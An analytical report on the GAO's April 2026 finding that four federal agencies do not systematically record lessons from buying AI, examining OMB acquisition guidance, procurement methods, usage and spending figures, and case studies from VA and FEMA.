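# The GAO's 2026 finding that federal agencies do not systematically collect lessons from buying AI

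## What the GAO reported and how federal agencies buy AI

On April 13, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons learned from their purchases of artificial intelligence (AI). The four were the Department of Defense (DOD), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA). A lesson learned is knowledge from a good or bad experience with one purchase that could change how officials make a later one. For example, officials might learn that a contract clause worked well, or that a vendor's model confuses one type of house with another. Collection is systematic when agency policy requires it and sets out a process for it, rather than leaving it to individual officials' initiative.

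The finding comes in the last part of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026, GAO-26-107859). GAO did the review at the request of Senators Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and Thom Tillis, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property. It examined which methods agencies use to buy AI, what difficulties they run into, and how ready they are to share what they know.

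GAO made recommendations only on the question about sharing. In nearly identical words, it recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies to require officials to collect lessons from AI acquisitions, including contract clauses that worked, and submit them to a repository that GSA manages. All four agencies agreed. GAO lists the recommendations as open, which means it has not yet confirmed that any agency has carried one out.

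GAO counted an AI product, service, licence, development effort or test as an acquisition if an agency paid for it through a contract or agreement. This definition excludes tools that an agency's own programmers build without a vendor.

### GAO, OMB and GSA

GAO is part of the legislative branch. It examines how agencies spend public money and recommends changes, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. It can publish its findings, inform Congress, and keep a recommendation open until GAO is satisfied.

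The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs executive agencies on how to manage themselves and expects them to write those instructions into their own policies. On April 3, 2025, it issued memorandum M-25-22, its guidance on acquiring AI (the OMB memo), under which agencies should share what they know about buying AI through a web-based repository. OMB assigned GSA to develop the repository.

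GSA runs contracts that the whole government can use, and in 2025 the president directed agencies to consolidate more of their purchasing with GSA. It is also responsible for the place where all agencies are supposed to send their lessons, but it was one of the four agencies that were not collecting their own. GAO measured agencies against a standard that OMB had set but made no recommendations to OMB.

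On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?* Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that some agencies were still using "AI" in early December.

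The administration also calls DOD the Department of War. As of late October, that name was based on an executive order, not a statute, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026). In July, the House passed a defense bill that would change the legal name, as AP reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), keeps the current legal name.

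### How a federal agency buys something

GAO divides a federal purchase into three phases. In the pre-award phase, officials work out what they need, plan the purchase and write a solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. In the award phase, they evaluate the offers, negotiate prices and choose a winner. In the post-award phase, they oversee the contractor's work, administer the contract and close it out. For AI, that oversight includes continuous monitoring, since a model's performance can decline over time. Officials may therefore not learn a lesson until a system is in use, when the people who could apply it are writing a solicitation for something else, perhaps in another department.

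Agencies typically buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, and their own supplements to it. In April 2025 the president ordered officials to cut the FAR to what statute requires and whatever else they judge necessary for simplicity, effective procurement, or economic and national security. The council in charge of the FAR has issued replacement text part by part, and most agencies already follow it while the formal rulemaking continues. GAO mostly cites the older text because it did most of its work before the switch.

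Under the FAR, officials can use streamlined procedures to buy commercial products and services, broadly those that a company sells or offers to the general public. An off-the-shelf chatbot can qualify. For something more specialised, an agency may award a new contract, and must then choose the contract type.

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the vendor delivers for a price both sides agree on in advance. This suits purchases where the agency can define its requirements fairly clearly. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays the vendor's allowable costs, subject to certain limits. Officials may use one when the requirements are still too loose to estimate the cost accurately.

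Agencies often know roughly what they will need but not how much or when. They can then use an indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity (IDIQ) contract, in which the agency and the vendor agree on terms first and the agency places orders later. Contracting officers must, as far as practicable, prefer to award these contracts to several vendors at once, and those vendors generally get a fair chance to compete for each order.

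GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, also called the Multiple Award Schedule or the GSA schedule, applies this across the government. It consists of catalogues in which preapproved vendors list related products and services at established prices, from office furniture to medical equipment. An agency places its order under a contract that GSA has already awarded. If the agency expects to buy the same kind of thing repeatedly, it can also set up a blanket purchase agreement, which fixes terms and prices for future orders but is not itself a contract.

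A contract also has to address intellectual property. The government usually obtains a licence to use what the vendor owns. "Data rights" determine what the government may do with data, software or a model's outputs, such as sharing them with a state government or later giving them to a competing vendor. The scope of those rights depends partly on who paid for the development and whether the product is commercial.

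Finally, Congress has authorized some agencies to enter into other transaction agreements, to which the FAR generally does not apply. DOD may use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production, subject to certain conditions. DHS had such authority too, but it had lapsed by October 2024. FAR-based contracts ordinarily include default clauses, some of which give the government a better view of the contractor's costs, but with other transaction agreements, officials have to decide which protections to include.

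### How much AI agencies use and buy

GAO wrote that federal agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Its source was *AI in Action* (2025), a post by Martorana, then the federal chief information officer. The numbers come from the inventories of AI "use cases" that most agencies must publish each year. Each entry describes one way an agency uses AI or is working towards using it. FedScoop reports that the total rose from 710 to 1,757, an increase of nearly 150%.

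GAO's figure was out of date a day after its report came out. OMB released the 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026, as Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) noted. The new inventory contains 3,611 use cases.

| Inventory year | Use cases | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024, total in December 2024 | 1,757 | 37 |
| 2024, later total | 2,133 | 41 |
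| 2025 | 3,611 | 56 |

Published growth rates differ because there are two totals for 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105% from the 1,757 use cases in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase, which fits the later total of 2,133. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives that later total but wrongly describes the rise from 2,133 to 3,611 as more than a doubling. Agency counts also differ. Brookings counted 41 agencies with individual use cases in 2025, while 56 made submissions.

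The growth is large on any of these baselines, but some of it probably comes from agencies reporting more of their AI use. Agencies fill in the inventories themselves, and Brookings thinks that clearer instructions from OMB account for part of the increase. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum. The inventories are also incomplete by design, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has agencies report common commercial AI only in consolidated form and exempts DOD. DOD keeps its own classified list, from which GAO learned of more than 200 AI-related activities.

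None of these figures counts acquisitions. Martorana wrote that agencies had developed in-house about half of the use cases in the 2024 inventory. For most of the 2025 entries, agencies did not report who did the work. Among the more than 1,600 for which they did, Brookings found that contractors had built around 63%, alone or with agency staff. For fully deployed systems, the share was 72%.

Spending is even harder to measure. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) has the latest figures, reporting $7.2 billion in obligations, the money that agencies have legally committed. The same contracts could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used them in full. Both figures cover contracts dated from September 2023 to March 2026, not a single year. GovWin's market analysis, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), used a different count and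 found $5.6 billion in obligations over three fiscal years, with growth of only 6% across the period. Because the two periods overlap and the definitions differ, the difference between the totals does not show a trend. GAO notes that Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government.

Brookings attributes 98.9% of the spending to DOD, which is exempt from the published inventory of AI uses. Anyone who judges federal AI buying from the inventory therefore sees hospitals, benefits offices and border checks, but not the department that accounts for nearly all the contract money. This concentration of spending also means that the four recommendations, though almost identical in wording, apply to very unequal amounts of money.

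### The argument in six premises

GAO did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes apart into six premises:

1. White House guidance asks agencies to share what they learn about buying AI.
2. Agencies cannot share what they do not record, and they do not record it systematically.
3. The cause is that no agency policy requires it.
4. The lessons are worth having.
5. Recording and sharing them would prevent mistakes.
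6. Changing agency policy would bring this about.

GAO could check some of this fairly directly. Its auditors could read the OMB memo and the agencies' AI policies, and ask officials whether they had written anything down. The claim that agencies cannot share what they do not record is a little too strong, because people also pass on knowledge by talking. GSA itself holds monthly meetings on AI for staff from across the government. But the claim is close enough to true for a web-based repository, because a lesson has to be recorded before anyone can upload it.

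GAO's claim about the cause rests on two pieces of evidence: officials said they did not document lessons systematically because no policy told them to, and the policies contained no such requirement. This establishes that the requirement was missing, but it is weaker evidence that its absence is what stopped them. Officials might also have lacked the time or been reluctant to put a disappointing purchase on record, and the missing requirement would be the easiest explanation to give an auditor.

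A case from VA shows how recorded lessons could be valuable without preventing mistakes. In January 2023 VA retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, having decided that it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost. Officials documented no lessons from it, although VA has several other AI acquisitions in suicide prevention. The teams on those acquisitions would probably have wanted to know what went wrong, but a record would have prevented a mistake only if someone on a later team had found it, seen that it applied and still been free to change the purchase.

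The recommendations depend on the last premise, and whether it holds depends on what kept officials from collecting lessons. A new policy could fix most of the problem if officials only lacked instructions and a form to fill in. But if they were short of time or wary of recording failure, the same policy might produce repository entries too thin or cautious for another buyer to use.

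## What the White House guidance asks agencies to share

The first premise depends on one document, OMB memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which has three themes. OMB wants agencies to benefit from competition between AI suppliers, preferably American ones, and so avoid vendor lock-in, where an agency depends on one supplier because switching has become too costly. It also wants agencies to track how well the AI they buy performs and manage the risks. Finally, it wants staff from different fields, such as contracting, cybersecurity, privacy and law, to work together on a purchase from early on.

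Most of the memo applies these themes to individual purchases, with provisions on testing, data rights and pricing. OMB deals with sharing knowledge between agencies mainly in section 3(g), a two-sentence paragraph.

### What section 3(g) says

OMB says GSA "will develop" the repository within 200 days, by October 20, 2025. Only executive branch agencies can use it. Agencies "should contribute" tools, resources and "data-sharing best practices", which "may include" standard contract clauses and negotiated prices for common AI systems. A footnote adds more examples, such as best practices for performance-based acquisition (specifying the results a vendor must achieve instead of how to do the work) and ways to write contract provisions on model documentation.

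GSA has to build the repository, but it is much less clear that anyone has to contribute to it. OMB says the memo contains both requirements and recommendations. It generally uses "must" for agency requirements, such as updating acquisition procedures.

The guidance can also be read more strictly, as requiring agencies to share. Section 3 is headed "Agency-level requirements", its opening line "directs agencies to" act, and 3(g) is titled "Contribute to a Shared Repository of Best Practices". OMB's later memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also refers to "the requirements of Section 3(g)", but in a footnote about material from GSA, whose duty nobody disputes. GAO's wording supports both readings. It writes that agencies "should" share knowledge, but describes its audit as assessing whether they were prepared to share it "as directed".

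The appendix to the OMB memo counts against the stricter reading. Its table of required actions includes GSA's duty to develop the repository (mislabeled as 3(f)) but no duty for agencies to contribute. On balance, it seems that contributing is only recommended, so an agency that contributes nothing has probably not broken a rule. Agencies can set such a rule for themselves, and GSA's directive on AI uses "must" for contributions to interagency repositories.

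### Sharing and collecting

The memo does not use the phrase "lessons learned." In 3(g), OMB asks mostly for the products of buying AI, such as clauses, prices and templates. Many of these are already in contract files, and an official could upload them without reviewing how the purchase turned out. GAO's two main examples of failures do not fit the request well, because neither is really a tool or a best practice. VA decided that its suicide-risk tool was not worth the extra cost, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, found that a damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart.

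OMB also gave agencies 270 days, until December 29, 2025, to bring their acquisition procedures into line with the memo. At a minimum, the updated procedures had to enable officials to do three things:

- review planned AI acquisitions and give feedback on performance and risk management
- convene a team of officials from different fields to take part in decisions
- use appropriate contract terms for intellectual property.

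The memo's list does not include collecting lessons, so an agency could have done everything on it by the deadline and still have failed GAO's test. The words "at a minimum" leave room for more, and agencies also had to comply with the memo's other requirements. But contributing to the repository is hard to count among those requirements if it is only a recommendation.

GAO calls collecting lessons "a necessary first step" towards sharing knowledge in the way OMB asks. This is persuasive for best practices, because an agency can't tell whether a contract clause is good practice without knowing how it worked, for example whether it let the agency hold the vendor to account when a model's accuracy fell. The people who managed the contract usually have that knowledge, and the agency loses it if they move on without writing it down. GAO's argument is less persuasive for negotiated prices, which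 an agency can copy out of the contract.

Even where it works, the answer does not fully support GAO's recommendations. OMB suggested that agencies contribute what they had developed, whereas GAO would require them to collect and submit lessons. GAO can recommend more than OMB requires, and its advice may well be good. But judged against the memo, the four agencies' failing was that they were unprepared for something OMB had encouraged.

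Other parts of the memo would generate lessons if agencies followed them. OMB says agencies should, as far as practicable, evaluate periodically whether an AI system is worth its cost, and set criteria for ending its use. It also says officials doing market research should draw on existing channels for sharing knowledge across the executive branch. But OMB does not ask the people who evaluate one system to pass their conclusions to the people researching the next.

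OMB requires agencies to gather reports of one kind of problem with purchased AI. Its December 2025 memo set out two principles for large language models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. Those policies "must include" a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. OMB has not asked for an equivalent process covering inaccurate models, unexpected costs or weak contract terms.

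### The 2024 memo

The OMB memo replaced M-24-18, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which the Biden administration issued on September 24, 2024. The earlier memo would have given GAO firmer text to rely on. Collaboration between agencies was part of one of its three main themes, and in it OMB told the council of agencies' chief AI officers to identify material on AI acquisition for agencies to collect and share. The first item for the council to consider was "lessons learned from successful and unsuccessful attempts to acquire AI", including issues that agencies had discovered in AI they had already bought. That would easily have covered VA's abandoned tool and FEMA's trouble with dwellings.

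| | 2024 memo (M-24-18) | 2025 memo (M-25-22) |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons learned | Named, from successes and failures | Not mentioned |
| Who gathers the material | Four senior officials in each agency "should work together" to collect it | Nobody named |
| Repository | GSA "should explore" ways of sharing, such as a repository | GSA "will develop" one within 200 days |
| Who can see the material | All executive branch agencies, and the public where possible | Executive branch agencies only |

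GSA's task therefore became firmer, while the request to everyone else became vaguer. The phrase "data-sharing best practices" appears in both memos. In 2024 it described material from interagency councils and other sources that GSA might put online. OMB appears to have kept that sentence, made GSA's role in it firmer, and cut the preceding list of things to collect. The memos don't show whether OMB meant to drop lessons learned or was only shortening the text.

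The 2024 and 2025 memos also differ in how they protect disclosure of AI testing. Under the 2024 memo, contracts could not prohibit agencies from disclosing how they tested an AI system or what they found. The 2025 version protects agencies' freedom to disclose "internally" how the vendor tests and with what results. This makes little difference to sharing if "internally" means within the whole executive branch, but if it means within one agency, a vendor could negotiate a term that keeps its test results out of the repository.

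The older memo's introduction uses the word "requires" for information-sharing, but its detailed provisions mostly use "should", as the later ones do. The memo also had little time to take effect, because OMB replaced it after 191 days. GAO attributes the rescission to an executive order of January 2025, but OMB states in the new memo that this memo rescinds the old one. Still, GAO began its audit in October 2024, when guidance that named lessons learned was only weeks old. That may partly explain why GAO framed its question as it did, although GAO does not say so.

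### Which purchases the memo covers

The memo applies to a contract if the agency issued the solicitation at least 180 days after the memo's date, that is, on or after September 30, 2025. It also applies when an agency uses an option to renew or extend an older contract after that date. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements that agencies had awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. All of them predate the memo, so its rules on contract terms could apply to them only through a later renewal or extension.

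It is less clear that the same cut-off limits what agencies should share. If it did, they would have had just 20 days, between the start date and the repository's due date, to learn anything from a covered contract. OMB presumably wanted older experience as well, and if so, GAO was right to ask about older purchases.

OMB also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. To apply this exclusion, officials ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The exclusion may cover one of GAO's 13 cases, in which GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. The software clearly has uses apart from AI, so the exclusion depends on whether it is a standard commercial product or one that the vendor specialised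 for GSA.

The exemptions for national security are more important. OMB's requirements do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memo as a whole does not apply to AI that an agency acquires as a component of a national security system. By law, national security systems include information systems whose use involves intelligence activities and those integral to a weapon. GAO does not discuss either exemption, so the following analysis is an inference from reading the texts together.

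The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), part of DOD, is one of the intelligence agencies in the statute that OMB cites. Its Maven programme uses AI to analyse imagery and identify potential targets for people to assess. Maven is probably exempt both because NGA runs it and because of what it does. The Army as a whole is not an intelligence agency, but its Cyclops software enhances targeting for the XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle, so it is very likely exempt as a component of a weapon.

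This complicates GAO's argument, because Maven is one of the two acquisitions that GAO presents as having lessons for other buyers. If the inference is correct, the guidance never asked NGA to share those lessons. OMB's December 2025 memo encourages agencies to apply its principles to national security systems where practicable, but OMB's acquisition memo does not.

An exemption does not prevent sharing, and GAO's recommendation to DOD covers all AI acquisitions. DOD could adopt the recommendation as its own policy and include Maven, but it would have to justify this by the usefulness of the lessons rather than by OMB's guidance. It is unclear how much of DOD's dominant share of federal AI contract money goes to national security systems, so the first premise is best supported for civilian agencies, which account for far less of the money.

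### Whether GSA has built the repository

Public documents do not show whether or when GSA opened the repository, or what it holds. Only executive branch agencies have access, so outsiders cannot check whether agencies are using it. There is a reasonable argument for this restriction, though, because officials may be franker about a vendor or a price if the vendor cannot read what they write.

The evidence suggests that GSA missed the October 20, 2025 deadline for the repository. That date fell during a government shutdown, and OMB's memo on reopening agencies is dated November 12 on the White House list. On December 11, more than seven weeks after the deadline, OMB wrote that best practices and new sample contract terms from GSA would go into "a shared repository, when available". "When available" might refer to the contract terms, but the full phrase would be a strange way to describe a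 site that agencies were already using.

Three weeks before the deadline, GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) raised the possibility that agencies could share lessons learned through USAi, a separate GSA platform for trying out AI models, if they wanted that feature. GSA did not commit to the idea.

GAO's recommendations mention "the GSA-managed repository", which implies that one existed in April 2026, but GAO did not say whether it was running or describe its contents. As of February 2026, GSA's public guide to buying AI through the agency listed contracts and general advice but did not mention a repository, and the menu of its *SI governance* page from October did not list one either. These omissions are weak evidence that there was no repository, because GSA has little reason to advertise a closed site to the public.

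OMB does not appear to have changed section 3(g) in the meantime. The White House list of memos runs to June 24, 2026, and no title on it suggests a replacement. Only the December 2025 memo is specifically about buying AI, and OMB says in that memo that it "complements" the acquisition memo. GSA still cited the acquisition memo as current policy in September 2026, when it announced new terms for ChatGPT.

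Some of what OMB wanted in the repository is now available elsewhere. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on October 1 that GSA had issued AI acquisition rules that officials could use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking. GSA also publishes prices for some of the AI tools it has negotiated for the whole government. GSA's *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide now available* introduced an earlier guide that came with a searchable dashboard of recent AI contract actions. The White House has also called for a GSA "procurement toolbox", but according to The Hill's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic AI models added to government purchasing system*, its purpose is to help agencies choose among models. An official could use these resources to find a rule, a price or a previous buyer, but would still have to know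 whom to call to find out why VA gave up on its suicide-risk tool.

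## How the GAO established that lessons were not being collected

GAO relied mainly on interviews to find out whether agencies were ready to share what they knew. Its auditors asked senior acquisition leaders and the officials behind 13 AI purchases whether and how they documented lessons, then read agency policies to corroborate some of the answers. This is good evidence that none of the four agencies had a system for collecting lessons, but weaker evidence of how much officials had written down on their own initiative.

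### The audit and its sample

The audit ran from October 2024 to April 2026 and covered the Department of Commerce and the four agencies that received recommendations. GAO picked DHS and DOD because their AI buying was relatively mature. DHS and VA also had many uses of high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or safety effects on people. GSA and Commerce have government-wide responsibilities for AI buying. At Commerce, the auditors spoke to acquisition leaders and looked mostly at government-wide work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, rather than at particular purchases. The finding about lessons concerns only the other four agencies.

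For the civilian agencies, the auditors looked for candidates in public AI inventories and news reports, then checked with officials that there was a contract behind each one. One agency's leaders suggested a recent use that was not in the public inventory. For DOD, the auditors went through the department's classified list with its officials, and GAO chose four activities from it. GAO wanted a mix of technologies, contract types, effects on the public and stages of progress, and ended up with these 13 acquisitions:

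| Agency | Acquisition | Purpose | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | Advanced Network Anomaly Alerting | Detects unusual network activity for DHS's cybersecurity agency | |
| DHS | Geospatial Damage Assessments | Assesses disaster damage in aerial images for FEMA | By February 2026 |
| DHS | Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities | Helps FEMA develop hazard mitigation plans | By February 2026 |
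| DHS | TSA PreCheck Touchless Identity Solution | Compares faces at airport security | |
| DOD | NIPRGPT | Air Force chatbot for use across DOD | |
| DOD | Cyclops | Enhances targeting for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle | |
| DOD | Project Linchpin | Army AI infrastructure, testing and evaluation | |
| DOD | Maven | Identifies potential targets in imagery for people to assess | |
| GSA | National Computerized Maintenance Management System Chatbot | Answers questions about facilities | |
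| GSA | USAi | Offers chatbots to agencies across the government | |
| VA | Automated Decision Support | Helps assess veterans' benefits claims | |
| VA | Persyst Analysis Software | Detects seizures and analyses trends | |
| VA | SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine | Searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking | January 2023 |

The 44 contracts and agreements that GAO analysed came from these acquisitions, but they support the finding about lessons less than their number suggests. GAO used them to study how agencies buy AI. Its description of how it examined sharing lists the OMB memo, the interviews and the policies, but does not mention searching the contract files for written lessons.

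GAO calls the 13 acquisitions a "nongeneralizable sample" because the auditors chose them by judgement to get a varied set. GAO can report that officials failed to record lessons from a particular purchase, but it can't estimate how often this happens across federal AI purchases, which would require a large enough random sample.

This limitation weakens the finding less than it might seem to. Collecting lessons systematically would require a process that covers AI purchases throughout a department. If officials on even one purchase had no such process to follow, the department probably either lacked one or did not enforce it. The auditors' choice of purchases also doesn't affect what a department's policy requires.

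The sample is a bigger problem for applying the finding to the whole government. GAO chose two of the four agencies because their AI buying was relatively mature, so less experienced agencies are unlikely to be much better at recording lessons, though GAO did not check this.

### The tool VA abandoned

VA's abandoned suicide-risk tool was the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, named after its vendor. VA already had a rules-based survey engine from Medallia for the same task, but it flagged many people who were not suicidal. VA described the problem in a November 2021 notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *AI Based Text Classifier for Identifying Suicidal Ideations in Patient Interaction* (2021). SoKat had earned the highest rating for language processing in a contest that VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute ran from December 2020 to June 2021. VA wrote that it was considering giving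 SoKat a contract without competition unless it found an off-the-shelf product at least as good, and it gave other companies six days to respond.

According to the extracts in GovForum's *AI Based Text Classifier for Identifying Suicidal Ideations in Patient Interaction*, the planned engine was to score every survey response, and staff at the Veterans Crisis Line would choose the score at which they stepped in. The engine also had to be more accurate than a rules-based system. In April 2022 SoKat announced that it had won the contract for a pilot, in a press release that GovForum reposted as *VA selects SoKat to pilot an AI-powered suicide ideation engine*.

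About nine months later, in January 2023, VA retired the engine before it entered production. Officials told GAO that it was not worth the extra cost, and they recorded no lessons.

VA must have compared the engine with what it already had, at least informally, to reach that conclusion. GAO does not report the engine's accuracy, its price or the threshold that crisis line staff preferred. A later team could have learned from a page or two on these points whether SoKat's model performed poorly, or worked well but cost too much. Those details could also have helped agencies that use contests to find vendors, since SoKat did very well in VA's contest and then failed to justify its cost in a pilot.

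GAO calls this a missed opportunity for VA's other AI acquisitions in suicide prevention. It does not name them, but VA's inventories include possible candidates. Government Executive (2025) found four use cases in the 2024 inventory that focused wholly or largely on identifying veterans at high risk. One searches the clinical notes of veterans in specialty care for post-traumatic stress disorder for signs of suicidal thinking, which is technically similar to SoKat's work. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) describes a planned project to analyse crisis line calls for signs of imminent risk.

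VA also kept doing the task it had hired SoKat for. In May 2024, its chief veterans experience officer, John Boerstler, described a language-processing tool that picks up worrying phrases in free-text survey answers (Nextgov/FCW, *VA is already using AI to identify and assist veterans in crisis*, 2024). The tool might have been the older survey software rather than a new purchase.

It is therefore easy to find people who might have wanted to read about SoKat, but much harder to show that the lack of recorded lessons harmed VA. Some of the other projects may have involved no vendor. The best known, REACH VET, is a model that identifies the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk. It dates from 2017, so lessons from SoKat could have influenced only later revisions. GAO wrote only that the other acquisitions "could have benefitted".

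VA had not ignored an instruction from OMB's acquisition memos either. It retired the tool 20 months before OMB issued the 2024 memo.

SoKat is unlikely to be an isolated loss, because VA often abandons AI projects. Its 2025 inventory listed 72 of the previous year's 227 use cases as retired, according to Nextgov/FCW. Not all of these will have been purchases, and some teams may have kept good notes. But GAO examined only three VA acquisitions, so its audit can't show what VA recorded about the rest.

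### The model FEMA corrected but did not document

FEMA officials did pass on what they had learned about their damage-assessment model, but they passed it to the vendor and kept no record.

The Geospatial Damage Assessments effort used AI to find damaged buildings in aerial images. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, a model trained on photographs from earlier disasters assessed the buildings, and human analysts checked the ones it had identified as damaged (ExecutiveGov, 2025). According to DHS, this reduced the number of structures that people had to review from over one million to 77,000.

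The model saved time because analysts did not look at most of the buildings. If they checked only the buildings it had marked as damaged, they could catch its false alarms but might never see a damaged home it had missed. Staff using the results would therefore need to know where the model was unreliable.

FEMA officials knew that the model had trouble with types of dwelling, and they told GAO they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions outside its training data. They gave the vendor input on improving the model's accuracy but did not document that input. GAO does not report how large the errors were or whether they affected any decision about aid.

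FEMA then decided to continue using the vendor for another 12 months. GAO was concerned that FEMA staff elsewhere in the country could use the same contract without knowing what their colleagues had found. This risk is more concrete than in the SoKat case, because the vendor and contract were the same and the people likely to read the lessons worked for the same agency. For example, a team responding to a disaster in a region with different housing would have had good reason to check more of the model's output by hand. The vendor may have a better record of the model's faults than FEMA does.

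The example became weaker before GAO published it, because DHS officials reported in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the effort. GAO mentions this in the appendix listing the 13 acquisitions but not in the main text, where it still warns about the 12-month extension. GAO had sent the agencies a draft dated January 15, and DHS returned corrections, so the news may have arrived after the auditors had written up the case. GAO does not say why FEMA stopped or whether anyone recorded lessons when it did.

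FEMA still assesses damage from images. According to a question-and-answer sheet from a June 2026 call on hurricane preparation, published by NAPSG Foundation (2026), FEMA performs geospatial damage assessments when it anticipates a request for a disaster declaration, or when regional, state or local officials ask for an assessment. The sheet does not state whether AI is involved. FEMA can also assess images from other people's drones, even video posted on YouTube by a member of the public. If FEMA buys another model for this work, it may have to process very mixed imagery, and what officials learned about the old model's limits would be useful again.

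### What the agencies' policies required

Officials at all four agencies said they did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI because they were not required to. GAO reviewed the departments' AI policies and found no such requirement. Senior leaders confirmed that the policies in effect as of September 2025 did not contain one.

GAO found that the agencies' internal policies "did not require them" to collect lessons, a finding that FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* quotes correctly. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (2026) wrongly reports that the policies "prohibit them from collecting lessons learned". GAO found no such prohibition. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) says officials blamed the policies for not motivating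 collection, which is a loose paraphrase but closer to what GAO wrote than ExecutiveGov's version.

The officials were free to record lessons. The VA team could have written a memo about SoKat in January 2023 without anyone's permission, so one has to ask why it didn't. If a policy had banned such records, the officials would have had no choice, and the agency could fix the problem by lifting the ban.

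GAO describes only "targeted reviews" of AI policies to corroborate certain statements, so it could have missed a general rule in an acquisition manual about recording lessons from all contracts, AI or not. But the senior leaders would probably have mentioned such a rule. The agencies could also have raised it when they commented on the draft, and all four instead accepted the recommendation.

When GAO reviewed the policies in September 2025, the agencies still had about three months to bring them into line with the OMB memo, and GSA's repository was not yet due. GAO does not say that it read the policies again after the December deadline, but the agencies' replies make it unlikely that they had added a requirement to collect lessons by then. In February 2026, DHS wrote that it "will update" its AI procurement guide to cover lessons learned, and GSA wrote that it had a plan to address the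 recommendation. Neither would have needed to promise this if the requirement already existed.

In January 2026, VA's inspector general reported that the department's health care arm had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW. The finding concerned patient safety rather than purchasing, and SoKat's engine, unlike generative AI, only classified text. Still, the finding suggests that VA's contracting staff were not the only ones without a process for recording problems with AI.

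In footnote 50, GAO acknowledged that two of the agencies had taken some steps toward collecting lessons. DOD's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, from June 2022, stresses the importance of sharing knowledge. It assigned DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to develop an "Acquisition Toolkit" in coordination with the offices responsible for acquisition and research. The toolkit was to include standard language for solicitations, criteria for evaluating AI systems, and contract clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. GSA's *AI Guide for Government*, also from June 2022, recommends using lessons learned to improve results and help less experienced staff.

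DOD's planned toolkit would have contained much of what OMB later asked agencies to put in the shared repository. In an official strategy, DOD had assigned the work to a named office almost three years before the OMB memo. In September 2025, more than three years after the assignment, the toolkit was reportedly still under development. This is a reason to doubt that a written instruction will be enough on its own, though it isn't quite a test of GAO's remedy. DOD asked one central office to create a product, whereas GAO wants every department to make recording lessons a routine duty.

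GSA's guide fits GAO's explanation better. GSA had been advising others to use lessons learned since 2022 but did not require its own officials to collect them. Three years later it still was not collecting them systematically, so encouragement alone was evidently not enough.

### Whether the missing requirement was the cause

GAO concluded that the agencies' lack of preparation "stems from" the absence of processes or requirements in their policies, but its evidence cannot rule out other causes. All four agencies lacked a requirement, and none collected lessons systematically. To see whether a requirement makes a difference, GAO would have needed to compare them with at least one agency that had one, and it reports no such comparison. The only other evidence is the officials' own explanation. GAO does not say how many officials gave it or whether the auditors asked about other reasons.

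Lack of time and staff could explain the same facts. Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had limited access to technical experts, and some said this delayed acquisition tasks. A team that is already behind is unlikely to write up a finished project. Agencies also have the most trouble getting hold of the data scientists who could best explain why a model fell short.

Officials also had little to gain from recording lessons, because the benefit of writing up a purchase goes mostly to other teams, perhaps in another department and a year later. Officials at all the selected agencies told GAO that they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own, and that lessons from other federal buyers would have helped them. Yet they did not systematically record their own lessons, as one would expect when nobody is rewarded for doing so.

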